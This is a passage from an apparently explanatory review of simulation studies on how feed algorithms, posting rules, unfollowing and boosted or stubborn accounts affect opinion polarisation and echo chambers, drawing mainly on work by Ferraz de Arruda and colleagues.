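1/2 + (1/π) × [cos(2φ) × cos(πb/2) - sin(2φ)]

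and for type I with probability

1/2 - (sin(2φ)/2π) × (1 + cos(πb))

The table gives these probabilities for the main phases, with the outcomes that Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues found in their simulations.

| Reception rule | At b = 0 | At b = ±0.5 | At b = ±1 | Outcome in the simulations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type II, φ = 0 | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.50 | two peaks |
| Type II, φ = π/4 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 | close to flat |
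| Type II, φ = π/2 | 0.18 | 0.27 | 0.50 | one peak |
| Type II, φ = 3π/4 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.82 | close to flat |
| Type I, φ = 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | close to flat |
| Type I, φ = π/4 | 0.18 | 0.34 | 0.50 | one peak |
| Type I, φ = π/2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | close to flat |
| Type I, φ = 3π/4 | 0.82 | 0.66 | 0.50 | two peaks |

At φ = 0, type II reception favours friends with similar opinions. An agent with opinion 0 is never more than 1 away from anyone, while an agent at +1 is more than 1 away from half the population. The moderate agent therefore receives 82 per cent of its friends' posts and the extreme agent 50 per cent. Moderates keep moving and often drift outward, while agents that reach the extremes stay there longer, so the distribution of opinions has two peaks. At φ = π/2, reception favours friends who disagree. Moderates have few friends with distant opinions, so they receive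 only 18 per cent of their friends' posts and stay where they are, which produces a single peak in the middle.

The formulas also predict the phases at which the opinion distribution should switch between one peak and two. For type II, the probability stops depending on b when cos(2φ) = 0, at π/4 and 3π/4. Between these phases, agents at the centre receive fewer posts than agents at the ends, so there should be one peak. Outside them, there should be two. For type I, the probability stops depending on b when sin(2φ) = 0, at 0 and π/2, and there should be one peak between 0 and π/2 and two between π/2 and π. Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues report the same ranges and found nearly flat distributions around the same four phases. The calculation has no adjustable quantities, so the agreement is good evidence that it identifies the real cause.

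The shape of the distribution depends on whether some agents receive more posts than others, not on the total number of posts. Type II reception delivers 18 per cent of posts at φ = π/4 and 82 per cent at φ = 3π/4, and the distribution is close to flat in both cases. If the algorithm chose which friends' posts to show but gave every agent the same number, the distribution would stay flat at every phase.

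The two peaks at φ = 0 are therefore poor support for the usual worry about personalised feeds, even though they appear when the algorithm connects like-minded friends, as people with that worry would expect. Under uniform posting, a like-minded friend's posts are as random as anyone else's, so no agent becomes more extreme because its feed agrees with it. Agents accumulate at the extremes because those there have fewer like-minded friends and so receive fewer posts. On a real platform, a user with few like-minded friends might see more posts from other people instead, and then this mechanism would not operate.

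The probabilities in the table apply to an evenly spread population and change as the peaks grow. At φ = 0, this change limits the peaks' growth. If half the agents were at -1 and half at +1, an agent at any opinion would receive half of its friends' posts. Agents at the ends would then move as often as everyone else, and the camps would start to dissolve. At the calculated balance between peaks growing and dissolving, each end has only about 1.6 times as many agents as the centre, and the BC is about 0.6. That is above 5/9, so the distribution counts as bimodal, but it is closer to a flat distribution with raised ends than to two separate camps.

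At φ = π/2, the change reinforces the peak. As more agents gather at one opinion, more of their friends agree with them, and they receive fewer posts. If all agents held exactly the same opinion, the algorithm would deliver no posts, so their opinions would never change again. Under similarity posting, by contrast, agents in a consensus keep receiving posts that draw them back to the group.

### Who can meet whom

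Under uniform posting, up and down moves balance on any network. The other calculations assume that anyone can meet anyone, which physicists call a mean-field assumption. An agent's friends then have the same mix of opinions as the whole population. In the simulations, each agent instead has about eight fixed friends, and friends influence each other. Some agents have more friends than others, but under uniform posting this mainly affects how fast their opinions wander.

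Gleeson, Melnik and colleagues (2010), in *Accuracy of Mean-Field Theory for Dynamics on Real-World Networks*, compared mean-field predictions with simulations of several processes on 21 real networks. Accuracy depended on how many neighbours members had on average, and on how many neighbours those neighbours had. For some processes, the predictions were accurate even on networks with an average of four neighbours, if well-connected members tended to link to poorly connected ones. The random networks in the opinion model do not have that pattern, and Gleeson and colleagues did not test this model, so their results make the assumption reasonable but do not guarantee it.

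Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues provide more direct evidence from simulations on other kinds of network. They tried grids, random networks in which everyone has the same number of friends, networks with a few very popular agents and networks with two communities, using averages of about four and eight friends. With uniform posting, BC was much the same across all these networks at each of the two phases they compared, 0 and 1.473.

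The assumption fails when a network consists of two communities with very few friendships between them. In the simulated network, each pair of agents from different communities had a 0.00008 probability of being friends, so two communities of 500 agents each would have about 20 friendships between them. With uniform posting and type II reception at φ = 1.47, 23 of 50 runs ended in echo chambers, with the two communities on opposite sides of the issue, and the rest ended in consensus.

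The rates for an evenly spread population would put each community's peak at the centre, so neither community would favour a side. But at φ = 1.47, the algorithm delivers only 1 per cent of posts between friends who agree completely, so a tight group that forms away from the centre by chance barely moves afterwards. It also receives little news from the other community, because few friendships link the two. If each community settled on a side at random, the two would end on opposite sides in about half of the runs, close to the 46 per cent in the simulations.

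## Simulations with both rules varied and with unfollowing

When agents post everything, the algorithm can only change how often their opinions move. When agents choose what to post, the algorithm also affects what they read, because what each agent posts depends on its opinion. Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues ran every combination of posting and reception rules 50 times, both with fixed friendships and with unfollowing. They report the outcomes with little explanation, so most of the reasons below come from calculations with the published rules.

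### Fixed friendships and sudden flips in BC

The researchers compared two phases more closely. At φ = π, which has the same effect as φ = 0, BC was similar under both types of reception, and about as many agents ended below zero as above it. At φ = 1.473, BC differed widely between the two types. Most agents ended on the same side of zero, except under uniform posting.

BC sometimes jumped when φ changed only slightly, because the distribution went straight from one peak to two, or back, without flattening in between. With uniform posting, the distribution instead passed through a nearly flat stage as φ changed.

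These flips involve less change in opinion than they appear to. Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues found them only where balance was low, so nearly all agents were on one side both before and after the flip. For example, if the opinions of 1,000 agents form a bell curve around +0.8 with a standard deviation of 0.1, BC is 0.33. If ten of those agents move to -1, BC jumps to 0.76, although 99 per cent of the population still agrees. BC also flipped within a single run with unfollowing, switching between values that indicate one peak and two as a peak near +1 grew and shrank.

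### Two camps that became one

The most surprising run with fixed friendships used polarised posting and type II reception at φ = 1.473. Slides by Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues show its opinion distribution every million steps, up to 15 million. The population first split into two camps, then one camp grew as the other shrank, until almost everyone was near the same extreme. Averaged over many runs, BC rose to about 0.9 and then fell to a value typical of a single peak, so anyone who had stopped the simulation early would have reported strong polarisation.

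The split arises because the algorithm makes repulsion stronger than attraction. Under polarised posting, friends less than 1 apart attract each other on average and friends more than 1 apart repel each other. With equal reception, the attraction at a distance of 0.5 is exactly as strong as the repulsion at 1.5. At φ = 1.473, however, the algorithm delivers 8 per cent of posts between friends 0.5 apart and 78 per cent of posts between friends 1.5 apart, so the repulsion is about nine times as strong. A mean-field calculation for φ = π/2, where the formulas are simpler, predicts two equal camps with a BC of about 0.87, close to the peak in the simulations.

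Those two equal camps are unstable. Suppose that 60 per cent of agents are at +1 and 40 per cent at -1. The algorithm delivers almost every post between opponents and almost none between allies, so a member of the smaller camp receives about 60 per cent of its friends' posts and a member of the larger camp about 40 per cent. Agents at the two ends post the same items, so both camps read the same mix of content, but members of the smaller camp read more of it. Each of them is therefore 1.5 times as likely as a member of the larger camp to leave its camp in a given time.

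Because the smaller camp has only two-thirds as many members as the larger one, the two camps lose equal numbers of agents. With equal reception, the larger camp would lose more, which would bring the camps back toward equal size, but this algorithm removes that effect.

A second effect then favours the larger camp. Opinions within a camp vary, and in the calculation a typical member is about 0.8 from the centre. An agent crossing the middle is therefore less than 1 away from most members of both camps, and on average it moves toward whoever posts. The larger camp posts more, so its lead grows until hardly anyone is left on the other side. After that, most friends agree and the algorithm delivers almost no posts, so the consensus stays at the extreme. Chance differences early in a run determine which camp wins.

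### Two camps without echo chambers

Fixed friendships produced two peaks under a wider range of settings than unfollowing did, but usually without echo chambers. On a random network, friendships don't depend on opinions. If the population is split into two equal camps, an agent with eight friends has, on average, four from the opposing camp. The chance that at least seven of the eight belong to its own camp is 3.5 per cent. On the neighbour map, both camps then have friends whose opinions average close to zero.

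The other kinds of network gave similar BC values overall. They differed most under polarised posting at φ = 1.473, where results also varied most from run to run. With type I reception at that phase, a grid produced weak echo chambers. Ferraz de Arruda's team suggest that the long paths between distant agents made this possible. Agents on a grid have much the same surroundings as their friends, so distant regions can settle on different opinions.

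On a fixed network, clear echo chambers formed only when there were two communities with almost no friendships between them. In the runs described earlier, nearly half of which ended in echo chambers, only about 0.5 per cent of friendships crossed between the communities. The researchers also tried a network with about 10 per cent crossing, using polarised posting and type I reception. Many of those runs ended with two peaks close together rather than on opposite sides of the issue. The two sets of runs used different rules, so they do not show how much separation echo chambers need.

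Oliveira and colleagues tested whether an existing split between two communities would last. They placed 500 agents at +1 in one community and 500 at -1 in the other, with 1 per cent of ties between the communities and no unfollowing. Agents could repost items from memory, and the algorithm used type I reception. At φ = π/2, the camps remained under both polarised and similarity posting, however many new items entered the network. This was unavoidable under the formula, because type I reception at that phase delivers no posts between agents whose opinions are 0 or 2 apart. Every pair of agents started at one of those distances, so no agent could receive a post or change its opinion.

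At the other two phases tested, 0 and 3π/8, the outcome depended on posting. Polarised posting kept moderate items from spreading widely and sustained the split. Under similarity posting, most runs reached a single peak when at least 30 per cent of the items agents considered were new. Agents at +1 then share only items between 0 and +1, which draw their allies toward the centre.

### Why unfollowing removed the two camps

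With equal reception, no posting rule produced two peaks once agents could unfollow each other. Uniform posting and the mixed population gave nearly flat distributions. Similarity posting still gave one peak. Polarised posting also gave one peak, although it had produced two camps when friendships were fixed.

Unfollowing quickly breaks up friendships between opponents. Suppose an agent at +1 has a friend at -1. Under polarised or uniform posting, the agent moves away from half of the friend's posts on average. It unfollows the friend the first time this happens, because the chance of unfollowing is 1 at a distance of 2. With equal reception, the friendship therefore lasts about two posts, while an agent moving at random needs about 100 posts to travel half the scale. The replacement is random and may be another opponent, but that friendship won't last long either. Friends do not unfollow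 each other while they are less than 1 apart.

Under polarised posting, unfollowing removes exactly the friendships that push agents outward. The remaining friends attract each other. Opponents' posts no longer hold a camp at the end of the scale, and the camp tends to drift inward because its members cannot move past the limit. Once the two camps are less than 1 apart, new friendships between them survive and pull them together.

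Similarity posting also pulls friends' opinions together when they differ by less than 1, except for small effects near the ends of the scale. The result resembles bounded confidence with a limit of 1. In Hegselmann and Krause's simulations, a limit equivalent to 0.5 on this scale was enough for consensus.

The table compares the results with unfollowing to the most useful results with fixed friendships. All runs used random networks except the one on two communities.

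| Posting rule | Reception rule | Unfollowing | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polarised | Equal | No | two peaks |
| Polarised | Type II, φ = 1.473 | No | two peaks, then consensus at one extreme |
| Uniform | Type II, φ = 1.47 | No | one peak |
| Uniform, two communities | Type II, φ = 1.47 | No | echo chambers in 46% of runs, otherwise consensus |
| Polarised | Equal | Yes | one peak |
| Polarised | Type I, φ = 0.49 | Yes | nearly flat, with friends leaning the same way |
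| Similarity | Type I, φ = 1.47 | Yes | consensus, the clearest case |
| Similarity | Type II, φ = 0 | Yes | consensus |
| Mixed | Type II, φ = 1.47 | Yes | consensus |
| Uniform | Type I, φ = 2.65 | Yes | two peaks, no echo chambers |
| Uniform | Type I or II, φ near 1.5 | Yes | echo chambers |

The nearly flat result at φ = 0.49 fits the same reasoning. Under polarised posting, attraction is strongest at a distance of 0.5, but type I reception at this phase delivers only 8 per cent of posts at that distance. It delivers 92 per cent at a distance of 1.5, where friends repel and often unfollow each other. Friends therefore end up with similar leanings, but little draws them together into one group.

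### How posts from opponents produced echo chambers

With unfollowing, clear echo chambers appeared only under uniform posting with φ near 1.5. The network split into separate communities with opposed opinions, but the spread in the number of friends per agent barely changed. BC was also higher than at any other setting with unfollowing.

Under type II reception at φ = 1.47, a post reaches about 1 per cent of friends who share the poster's opinion exactly, 40 per cent of friends at a distance of 1 and 99 per cent of friends at a distance of 2. This algorithm, which produced echo chambers, therefore showed people posts from their opponents and hid posts from their allies. Under type I reception at the same phase, a post reaches about 1 per cent of friends at a distance of 0, 99 per cent at 1, 60 per cent at 1.5 and 1 per cent at 2. Type I reception hides posts between complete opposites but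 still delivers them between many friends who disagree enough to unfollow each other.

Under uniform posting, opponents' posts cannot make agents more extreme by offending them, because an opponent's posts are as random as an ally's and equally likely to move the reader up or down. An agent moves away from between a quarter and a half of the random items it receives, depending on its own opinion. It may then unfollow the poster if the poster is an opponent, but not if the poster is an ally. An algorithm that mostly delivers opponents' posts therefore gives agents many chances to unfollow opponents.

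Few posts pass between agents who remain friends. When friends' opinions are up to 0.25 apart, type II reception at φ = 1.47 delivers at most about 1 per cent of posts. An agent whose friends all hold similar opinions therefore receives almost no posts, and its opinion stops changing. Agents whose friends hold more distant opinions keep receiving posts, and their opinions keep changing until they too are surrounded by friends with similar opinions.

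This explains why groups form but not why there are two. Part of the reason is how unfollowing changes the rate at which agents receive posts. The table gives the calculated chance of receiving a given friend's post at φ = 1.47, both for an agent whose friends are a random sample of an evenly spread population and for one whose friends are all less than 1 away.

| Reception and friends | At b = 0 | At b = ±0.5 | At b = ±1 |
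|---|---|---|---|
| Type II, random friends | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.44 |
| Type II, friends less than 1 away | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.12 |
| Type I, random friends | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.50 |
| Type I, friends less than 1 away | 0.44 | 0.33 | 0.44 |

Under uniform posting, agents gather at the opinions where they receive the fewest posts. On a fixed random network with type II reception, this is the centre of the opinion range. Unfollowing removes the friends with distant opinions who kept agents near the ends of the range moving, and agents then receive the fewest posts around -0.5 and +0.5. The same is true under type I reception, which may be why both types produced echo chambers.

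As the two groups grow, the distance between them starts to matter. If they are a little less than 1 apart, friendships between them survive and still carry many posts, so the agents keep moving. If they are well over 1 apart, those friendships end and both groups stop posting. The scale is only 2 long, so it has no room for three groups all more than 1 apart. The population can therefore settle into either two distant groups or a single consensus. The calculation suggests that two groups start forming first, but it assumes an evenly spread population and cannot show how a run ends.

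The finding that only uniform posting leads to echo chambers depends on details of the model. de Arruda and colleagues later used one-way ties and 10,000 agents instead of about 1,000. With polarised posting and type I reception, they found echo chambers at φ = 0.785 and consensus at φ = 1.473. They attribute the difference from the earlier results to the one-way ties, although the network was also larger. At φ = 0.785, the algorithm delivers every post at a distance of 1.5 and none at 0.5, so it again favours posts from opponents over posts from moderately close friends. The split was weak, with an average BC of 0.58, barely above that of a flat distribution.

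### Comparison with the filter-bubble account

In the model by Ferraz de Arruda's team, agents choose new friends at random but end up among like-minded agents because only those friendships last. The usual account of filter bubbles starts instead with limited exposure to diverse views. *How Recommendation Algorithms Shape Social Networks* (2026) summarises research suggesting that algorithms limit this exposure, either by filtering content or by suggesting new ties, and that this may lead to echo chambers. In the simulation described in *Segregation Before Polarization*, recommendations based on opinion create like-minded ties by design.

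The setting closest to a filter bubble combines similarity posting with type II reception at φ = 0. Users share only what they like, and the algorithm favours friends who agree. With unfollowing, this setting led to consensus. Most posts came from people with fairly similar opinions, and these posts drew readers closer together. The algorithm also delivered half of the posts at a distance of 1, enough to connect moderates with both sides. A stricter filter with a much shorter cutoff distance might have left separate groups, as bounded confidence does.

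Uniform posting with type I reception at φ = 2.65 also favours like-minded friends. The algorithm delivers 78 per cent of posts between friends whose opinions are 0 apart and 92 per cent at 0.5, but only 8 per cent at 1.5. The simulations produced two opinion peaks without signs of echo chambers. Like-minded friends kept receiving each other's posts, so their opinions kept changing and friends who had agreed could drift apart. Hiding most posts between friends 1 to 1.5 apart also protected those friendships from unfollowing.

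In the runs with unfollowing, posting had a larger effect than Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues suggest in slides from 2023, where they conclude that the algorithm appears to affect the final opinions more than posting does. With type I reception at φ = 1.47, uniform posting led to echo chambers, while similarity posting led to the clearest consensus. Uniform posting is the least realistic of the rules, because it requires people to pass on everything they see, including material that contradicts their views. The echo chambers are therefore better evidence that an algorithm can separate people by showing them their opponents than that real platforms do so.

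In both accounts, people end up connected mostly to others who agree with them, so the final friendships would not reveal which process had been at work. The accounts differ in the posts that led to those connections and in how many posts still arrive. People in a filter bubble see many posts they agree with, while people in this model's echo chambers see almost no posts at all. To tell the two apart on a real platform, researchers would need records of what users saw before they unfollowed someone, as well as a map of who follows whom.

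## Simulations with boosted accounts and users who never change their minds

In the original model, every agent's posts go through the same reception rule, but real platforms favour some accounts over others. Twitter, now X, used to verify accounts it considered active, notable and authentic. It now sells verification by subscription and ranks subscribers' posts higher in replies and searches. France's campaign-finance commission considered this a form of sponsored advertising and decided not to let candidates subscribe before the 2024 elections. In 2023, de Arruda and colleagues extended the model to find out how boosting some accounts might affect polarisation, and published a journal version in 2024.

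The researchers added two user traits. Every follower of a priority user receives all of that user's posts, however far apart their opinions are. A stubborn user never changes its opinion, although it can still unfollow others. They call a user with both traits an ideologue, whether its opinion is extreme or moderate.

| User type | Posting rule | Who receives the posts | Changes its opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
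| Normal | Polarised | Depends on type I reception | Yes |
| Priority | Polarised | All followers | Yes |
| Priority advocate | Similarity | All followers | Yes |
| Stubborn | Similarity | Depends on type I reception | No |
| Ideologue | Similarity | All followers | No |

Ties were now one-way. Each user followed a fixed number of accounts, but an account could gain or lose followers. The networks had 10,000 users, who each followed about eight others on average. Each run lasted 100 million steps, or about 10,000 turns per user. The researchers ran most settings 100 times, but did 500 runs when looking for tipping points. They measured polarisation among normal users only, so the fixed opinions of stubborn users did not count directly.

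### The homophilic bimodality coefficient

BC ignores who follows whom, so de Arruda and colleagues introduced a version that takes this into account, the homophilic bimodality coefficient, or BC_hom. They rotate the neighbour map by 45 degrees and calculate BC from the agents' positions along the diagonal that runs from lower left to upper right. If an agent has opinion b and the accounts it follows have an average opinion b_NN, its position on the diagonal is

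(b + b_NN)/√2

Dividing every value by the same number does not change BC, so BC_hom is the BC of the sums b + b_NN. The researchers illustrate BC_hom with four cases.

| Case | BC | BC_hom |
|---|---|---|
| Two camps that mostly follow their own side | 0.583 | 0.667 |
| Consensus | 0.237 | 0.226 |
| Two camps that mostly follow each other ("conflict") | 0.961 | 0.415 |
| Two camps without a clear division in who follows whom | 0.961 | 0.926 |

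In the conflict case, a user at +0.8 who follows only people at -0.8 has a sum of 0, and so does a user at -0.8 who follows only people at +0.8. Both camps therefore form a single peak, so BC_hom is low even though BC is high.

BC_hom can't distinguish the last case from echo chambers, as the researchers acknowledge. If users follow both sides equally, b_NN is close to 0 for everyone and the sum is close to the user's own opinion, so BC_hom is almost the same as BC. In the two eight-agent networks described earlier, the sums are -0.8 and +0.8 in the mixed network and -1.2 and +1.2 in the one with echo chambers. Both networks get the same score because BC ignores the distance between peaks. A high BC_hom rules out camps whose members mainly follow the other camp, but only the map can show whether the camps are echo chambers.

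The researchers also compared BC_hom to an existing measure based on how far apart opposing opinions are in the network. The correlations were at least 0.97, which shows that the two measures respond similarly as opinions become more extreme. Each correlation was calculated at a fixed level of division between two communities, so the result does not show whether the measures also agree as the network becomes more divided.

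### Why the starting case splits

For most experiments, the researchers started from φ = 0.785, or π/4, where average BC was highest. At this phase, the probability that a follower at distance y receives a post is

(1 - sin(πy))/2

The algorithm therefore blocks posts at a distance of 0.5, where polarised posting attracts followers most strongly, and delivers every post at 1.5, where polarised posting repels followers most strongly. Multiplying the two effects makes the maximum repulsion eight times as strong as the maximum attraction.

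Users therefore tend to unfollow opponents and keep following accounts on their own side. Those accounts attract them weakly, which would explain why the camps stay broad and average BC is only 0.58.

In the 2022 runs with unfollowing, clear echo chambers appeared only under uniform posting. The phase is unlikely to explain the difference from the later results, because π/4 was almost certainly among the phases tested in 2022. The two sets of results may also be more alike than their descriptions suggest. Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues called their nearly flat result for polarised posting at φ = 0.49 a tendency towards echo chambers, because friends leaned the same way. The later paper describes a similar pattern as echo chambers.

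The later paper attributes the difference to one-way ties but does not explain how they would cause it. They may protect users who already follow like-minded accounts. With two-way ties, a stranger looking for a new friend can connect to such a user, who then starts receiving the stranger's posts. One-way ties prevent this because the accounts a user follows change only when that user unfollows someone.

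The larger network could also matter. Neither paper reports a test that changes one factor at a time, which researchers would need to separate the two explanations. Oliveira and colleagues later combined one-way ties with 1,000 agents, but their runs with unfollowing on a random network used φ = π/2. Without reposting, those runs ended in consensus, as the larger one-way networks did at the nearby phase of 1.473.

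### Boosting ordinary users

De Arruda's team started from the split population at φ = 0.785 and gave priority to a growing share of users. BC_hom fell as the share rose, and faster when the priority users posted only items they agreed with. Even then, almost 20 per cent of users would have needed priority for the echo chambers to disappear, which the researchers consider too many for a real platform.

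Boosting reduces polarisation here because it exempts users from an algorithm that favours hostile encounters. A priority user's posts also reach followers whose opinions are 0.5 away, whom the algorithm would otherwise have excluded and whom the posts attract most strongly. If every user had priority, reception would be equal, which led to a single peak in the 2022 runs with polarised posting and unfollowing. The finding therefore depends on how divisive the original algorithm was, so it is weak evidence that boosting accounts would reduce polarisation on a platform with a different one.

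Under polarised posting, posts have no effect on average on followers who share the poster's opinion. Similarity posting draws a group near one end of the scale toward the centre, so priority advocates who post this way draw their own camps inward.

### Stubborn extremists

Adding stubborn users to the split population, half at -1 and half at +1, had the opposite effect and raised BC_hom. At every share tested, BC_hom rose more if these users also had priority. Even a few per cent of them could offset some of the reduction in polarisation from boosting ordinary users. The pattern was similar in networks where a few accounts start with very many followers.

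The researchers then changed φ to 1.473, a value at which normal users alone reach consensus, and added stubborn extremists again. When these made up 2.4 per cent of the population, about half of the 500 runs ended with a BC_hom above 5/9. Ideologues had the same effect at only 1.9 per cent. In a network of 10,000, that is 240 stubborn extremists or 190 ideologues.

At these thresholds, a split is about as likely as not. The researchers count runs with BC_hom above 5/9 as echo chambers. BC_hom alone is not enough to establish this, but the interpretation is plausible because unfollowing tends to break ties between users whose opinions differ by more than 1.

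A short calculation suggests why so few extremists can have such a large effect. A stubborn user at +1 posts only items above 0, and each post moves a follower at 0 up by 0.03 on average. A follower who received posts only from such users would settle around +0.75. Normal users who influence each other can end up between their starting opinions, but a stubborn user never moves toward its followers.

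The calculation also suggests why priority lowers the threshold by only about a fifth. Even without priority, a stubborn user at +1 reaches 99 per cent of its followers at 0, because reception at φ = 1.473 is highest at a distance of 1. It reaches only 40 per cent of followers at +0.5 and 8 per cent at +0.75. Priority therefore adds little to an extremist's influence on moderates. It may mainly keep followers who have already moved toward the extremist from drifting back.

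### Stubborn centrists

The researchers also placed stubborn users at 0 in the split population at φ = 0.785. With priority, these centrists brought the others together around the centre, although opinions remained widely spread. Without priority, the others tended to form a single peak when the centrists made up about 0.8 per cent of users, but two peaks when there were slightly more centrists. When the centrists exceeded 3 per cent, the others became highly polarised, according to the 2023 preprint.

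The unfollowing rule gives stubborn centrists a large advantage. Nobody can be more than 1 away from an opinion of 0, so a stubborn centrist never loses a follower. Whenever a user unfollows someone else and follows a random account instead, a stubborn centrist may gain a permanent follower. When stubborn centrists made up about 20 per cent of users, hardly any ties connected two normal users, compared with 64 per cent if ties were random. Stubborn extremists attract far fewer ties. When they made up half of all users, about 20 per cent of ties still connected two normal users, compared with 25 per cent if ties were random.

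De Arruda's team do not explain why unboosted centrists leave the others polarised, but the reception rule may. At φ = 0.785, the algorithm delivers no posts at an opinion distance of 0.5. A user who follows only centrists and drifts to -0.5 or +0.5 therefore stops receiving posts and stays there. This should produce two narrow peaks and a high BC, even though both groups are fairly moderate and follow the same accounts. If so, the polarisation depends on the exact distance at which the reception curve reaches zero, and calling these users highly polarised overstates their disagreement.

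Priority removes this barrier, so the centrists' posts reach followers at the distance where the posts attract them most strongly. Followers still move 0.1 with every post, often in the wrong direction, which keeps their opinions spread out. If they followed only boosted centrists, the standard deviation of their opinions would be about 0.28, consistent with the wide spread in the simulations.

### Boosted accounts on X

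The model's priority rule is much simpler than the boosts on X. Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *A Code-Level Audit of X*, examined the code that X has published for its recommendation system. The 2023 version multiplied the ranking scores of paying accounts' posts by 4 for followers and by 2 for other viewers, whereas priority in the model affects followers only. A higher score on X makes a post more likely to appear but does not guarantee that every follower receives it.

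The version released in 2025 no longer uses these multipliers. Verification is now one input to a ranking model that X has not published, so it is impossible to tell from the code whether paying for verification raises or lowers a post's score. Bekavac and Mayer did not examine a separate, rewritten version that X released in January 2026.

Even while the multipliers existed, paying may not have increased an account's visibility. Efstratiou, Duskin and colleagues (2025), in *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court*, compared the algorithmic feeds of 806 American Twitter users from February 2023 with the posts each user would have seen in chronological order. Paid verification made no difference to visibility compared with no verification.

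Elon Musk, the platform's owner, gained the most visibility. In a politically balanced group of 376 participants, his account appeared in 94 chronological feeds and 179 algorithmic ones. Accounts that he replied to or reposted also tended to gain visibility, as did accounts that posted more agitating content. The study is observational and predates the code release by a month, although Efstratiou and colleagues think that the same or a very similar algorithm was very likely running. Their results suggest that a simulation of boosted accounts should not assume that every subscriber gets the same extra reach.

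Verified accounts appear to have an advantage in replies. *In Bad Faith* (2026), a study of discussions on X, found that verified accounts' replies had an average position of 32.8, compared with 59.8 for unverified accounts. It classified 81.3 per cent of verified accounts' interactions as bad faith, compared with 68.3 per cent overall. The sample covered only high-engagement posts by mainstream media and government accounts, so these percentages may not apply to the rest of the platform. They suggest that boosted users can behave differently from others, as ideologues do in the model. However, users who argue in bad faith may still change their minds, and de Arruda's team had no data from X to estimate how many boosted users are stubborn.

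## Other simulations with different rules, including language-model agents

Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues assume that people often shift their opinions away from posts they disagree with, that posts carry random items from outside the network, and that friends stay connected unless their opinions are more than 1 apart. Other modellers make different assumptions, and comparing the results helps separate conclusions that hold widely from those that depend on one set of rules.

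### Two camps without repulsion

Baumann and colleagues, in *Modeling echo chambers and polarization dynamics in social networks*, built a model in which opponents never push each other apart. An agent's opinion x can be any number. Its sign gives the agent's side, and its size gives the strength of the agent's conviction. The opinion changes at the rate

dx_i/dt = -x_i + K × Σ tanh(αx_j)

where the sum covers every agent j currently influencing agent i. The term -x_i makes opinions fade toward 0 when agents have no contact. The other term pushes the agent toward the side of each contact. The function tanh runs from -1 to +1, which limits the push from even the most extreme contact. K sets the strength of influence. The researchers call α the controversialness of the topic, and a higher α means that moderates push harder. Two agents at +0.2 and +0.5 can therefore drive each other past +0.5,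 whereas agents on opposite sides pull each other toward the centre.

At each step, some of the 1,000 agents become active and contact ten others. The chance of contacting a particular agent is proportional to d^(-β), where d is the distance between the two agents' opinions. When β is 0, agents choose at random. When β is 3, they are eight times as likely to choose an agent whose opinion is 0.5 away as one whose opinion is 1 away.

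With K at 3, the model had three outcomes. On an uncontroversial topic (α = 0.05), all opinions went to 0. On a controversial topic (α = 3), everyone ended up with strong opinions on the same side when contacts were random, and two opposed camps formed when β was 3.

Baumann and colleagues also derived an approximate value of α at which neutrality breaks down, which is about 0.54 with K at 3 and their other settings. The same settings imply that an agent of average activity, surrounded by committed allies, settles at an opinion of about 1.8, although every agent started between -1 and +1. The most active agents would settle near 16, because they have many more contacts pushing their opinions away from neutral.

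Like-minded contact and mutual reinforcement are therefore enough to produce long-lasting polarisation without repulsion. For moderate values of β, the two camps eventually merge, as they did in the earlier run with polarised posting and fixed friendships, but the time this takes grows at least exponentially with β.

In this model, contact with opponents moderates both sides, whereas the clearest echo chambers in the simulations by Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues came from an algorithm that delivered opponents' posts. Mixing everyone at random does not produce moderation on a controversial topic, however, because whichever side becomes dominant pulls everyone to its own extreme. β covers like-minded contact whether users or algorithms cause it, so the model cannot be used to separate the two causes.

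### Unfollowing with less tolerance

*Social Influence and Unfollowing Accelerate the Emergence of Echo Chambers* (Sasahara, Chen and colleagues, 2019) combines bounded confidence with unfollowing. Each agent sees the ten latest posts from the accounts it follows. It ignores posts more than 0.4 from its own opinion and moves part of the way toward the average of the rest. Suppose an agent at +0.1 sees posts at +0.3, +0.4 and -0.8. It ignores the last one, and if the influence strength is 0.5, it moves halfway to +0.35, the average of the other two, and ends at +0.225. The agent then either reposts something it agrees with or posts its own opinion. With a set probability, it also unfollows an account whose post it ignored and follows another.

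Networks of 100 agents typically split into two separate groups, each with its own shared opinion. When agents could influence each other but not unfollow, opinions could still split after a long time, but the network did not change. When they could unfollow but not influence each other, like-minded agents slowly gathered together and no opinions changed. Separate groups formed much faster with both processes than with either alone.

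The researchers tried three ways for agents to choose the new account: at random, from the writers of reposted messages on their screen, or from recommendations of accounts that had recently posted something they agreed with. All three produced similar numbers of groups with similar differences between them. Recommendations made the groups form more than twice as fast. Choosing the writers of reposted messages doubled the number of closed triangles, in which an agent follows two accounts and one of those also follows the other, so the same message can arrive by two routes. In this model, echo chambers form even without a recommendation algorithm, but the algorithm affects how soon they form and how tightly knit they are.

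These results seem to conflict with those of Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues, whose agents also chose new friends at random. With equal reception, unfollowing removed the two camps in their simulations, whereas here it helped to create them. The likely reason is that their agents tolerate larger differences of opinion. Friends less than 1 apart never unfollow each other and, under polarised or similarity posting, draw each other closer, so two groups 0.6 apart would merge. In the model by Sasahara and colleagues, influence stops at 0.4, so the same groups would separate. When Sasahara and colleagues made agents tolerant enough, their networks also reached a single shared opinion.

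### Yes-or-no opinions and a filter

Many decisions, such as votes, leave no room for intermediate opinions. Peralta, Neri and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of algorithmic bias and network structure on coexistence, consensus, and polarization*, studied agents who hold one of two opinions, with a filter that hides each disagreeing neighbour with probability b. If a share x of an agent's neighbours disagree with it, the share among those it can still see is about

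(1 - b)x / (1 - bx)

The researchers compared several forms of influence, ranging from copying a random neighbour to adopting the view of the majority of neighbours. In both cases, agents also sometimes change their opinions at random.

When agents copied individuals, the filter led to polarisation, in which two communities in the network settled on opposite opinions. When agents followed the majority, the filter instead helped both opinions survive side by side throughout the network.

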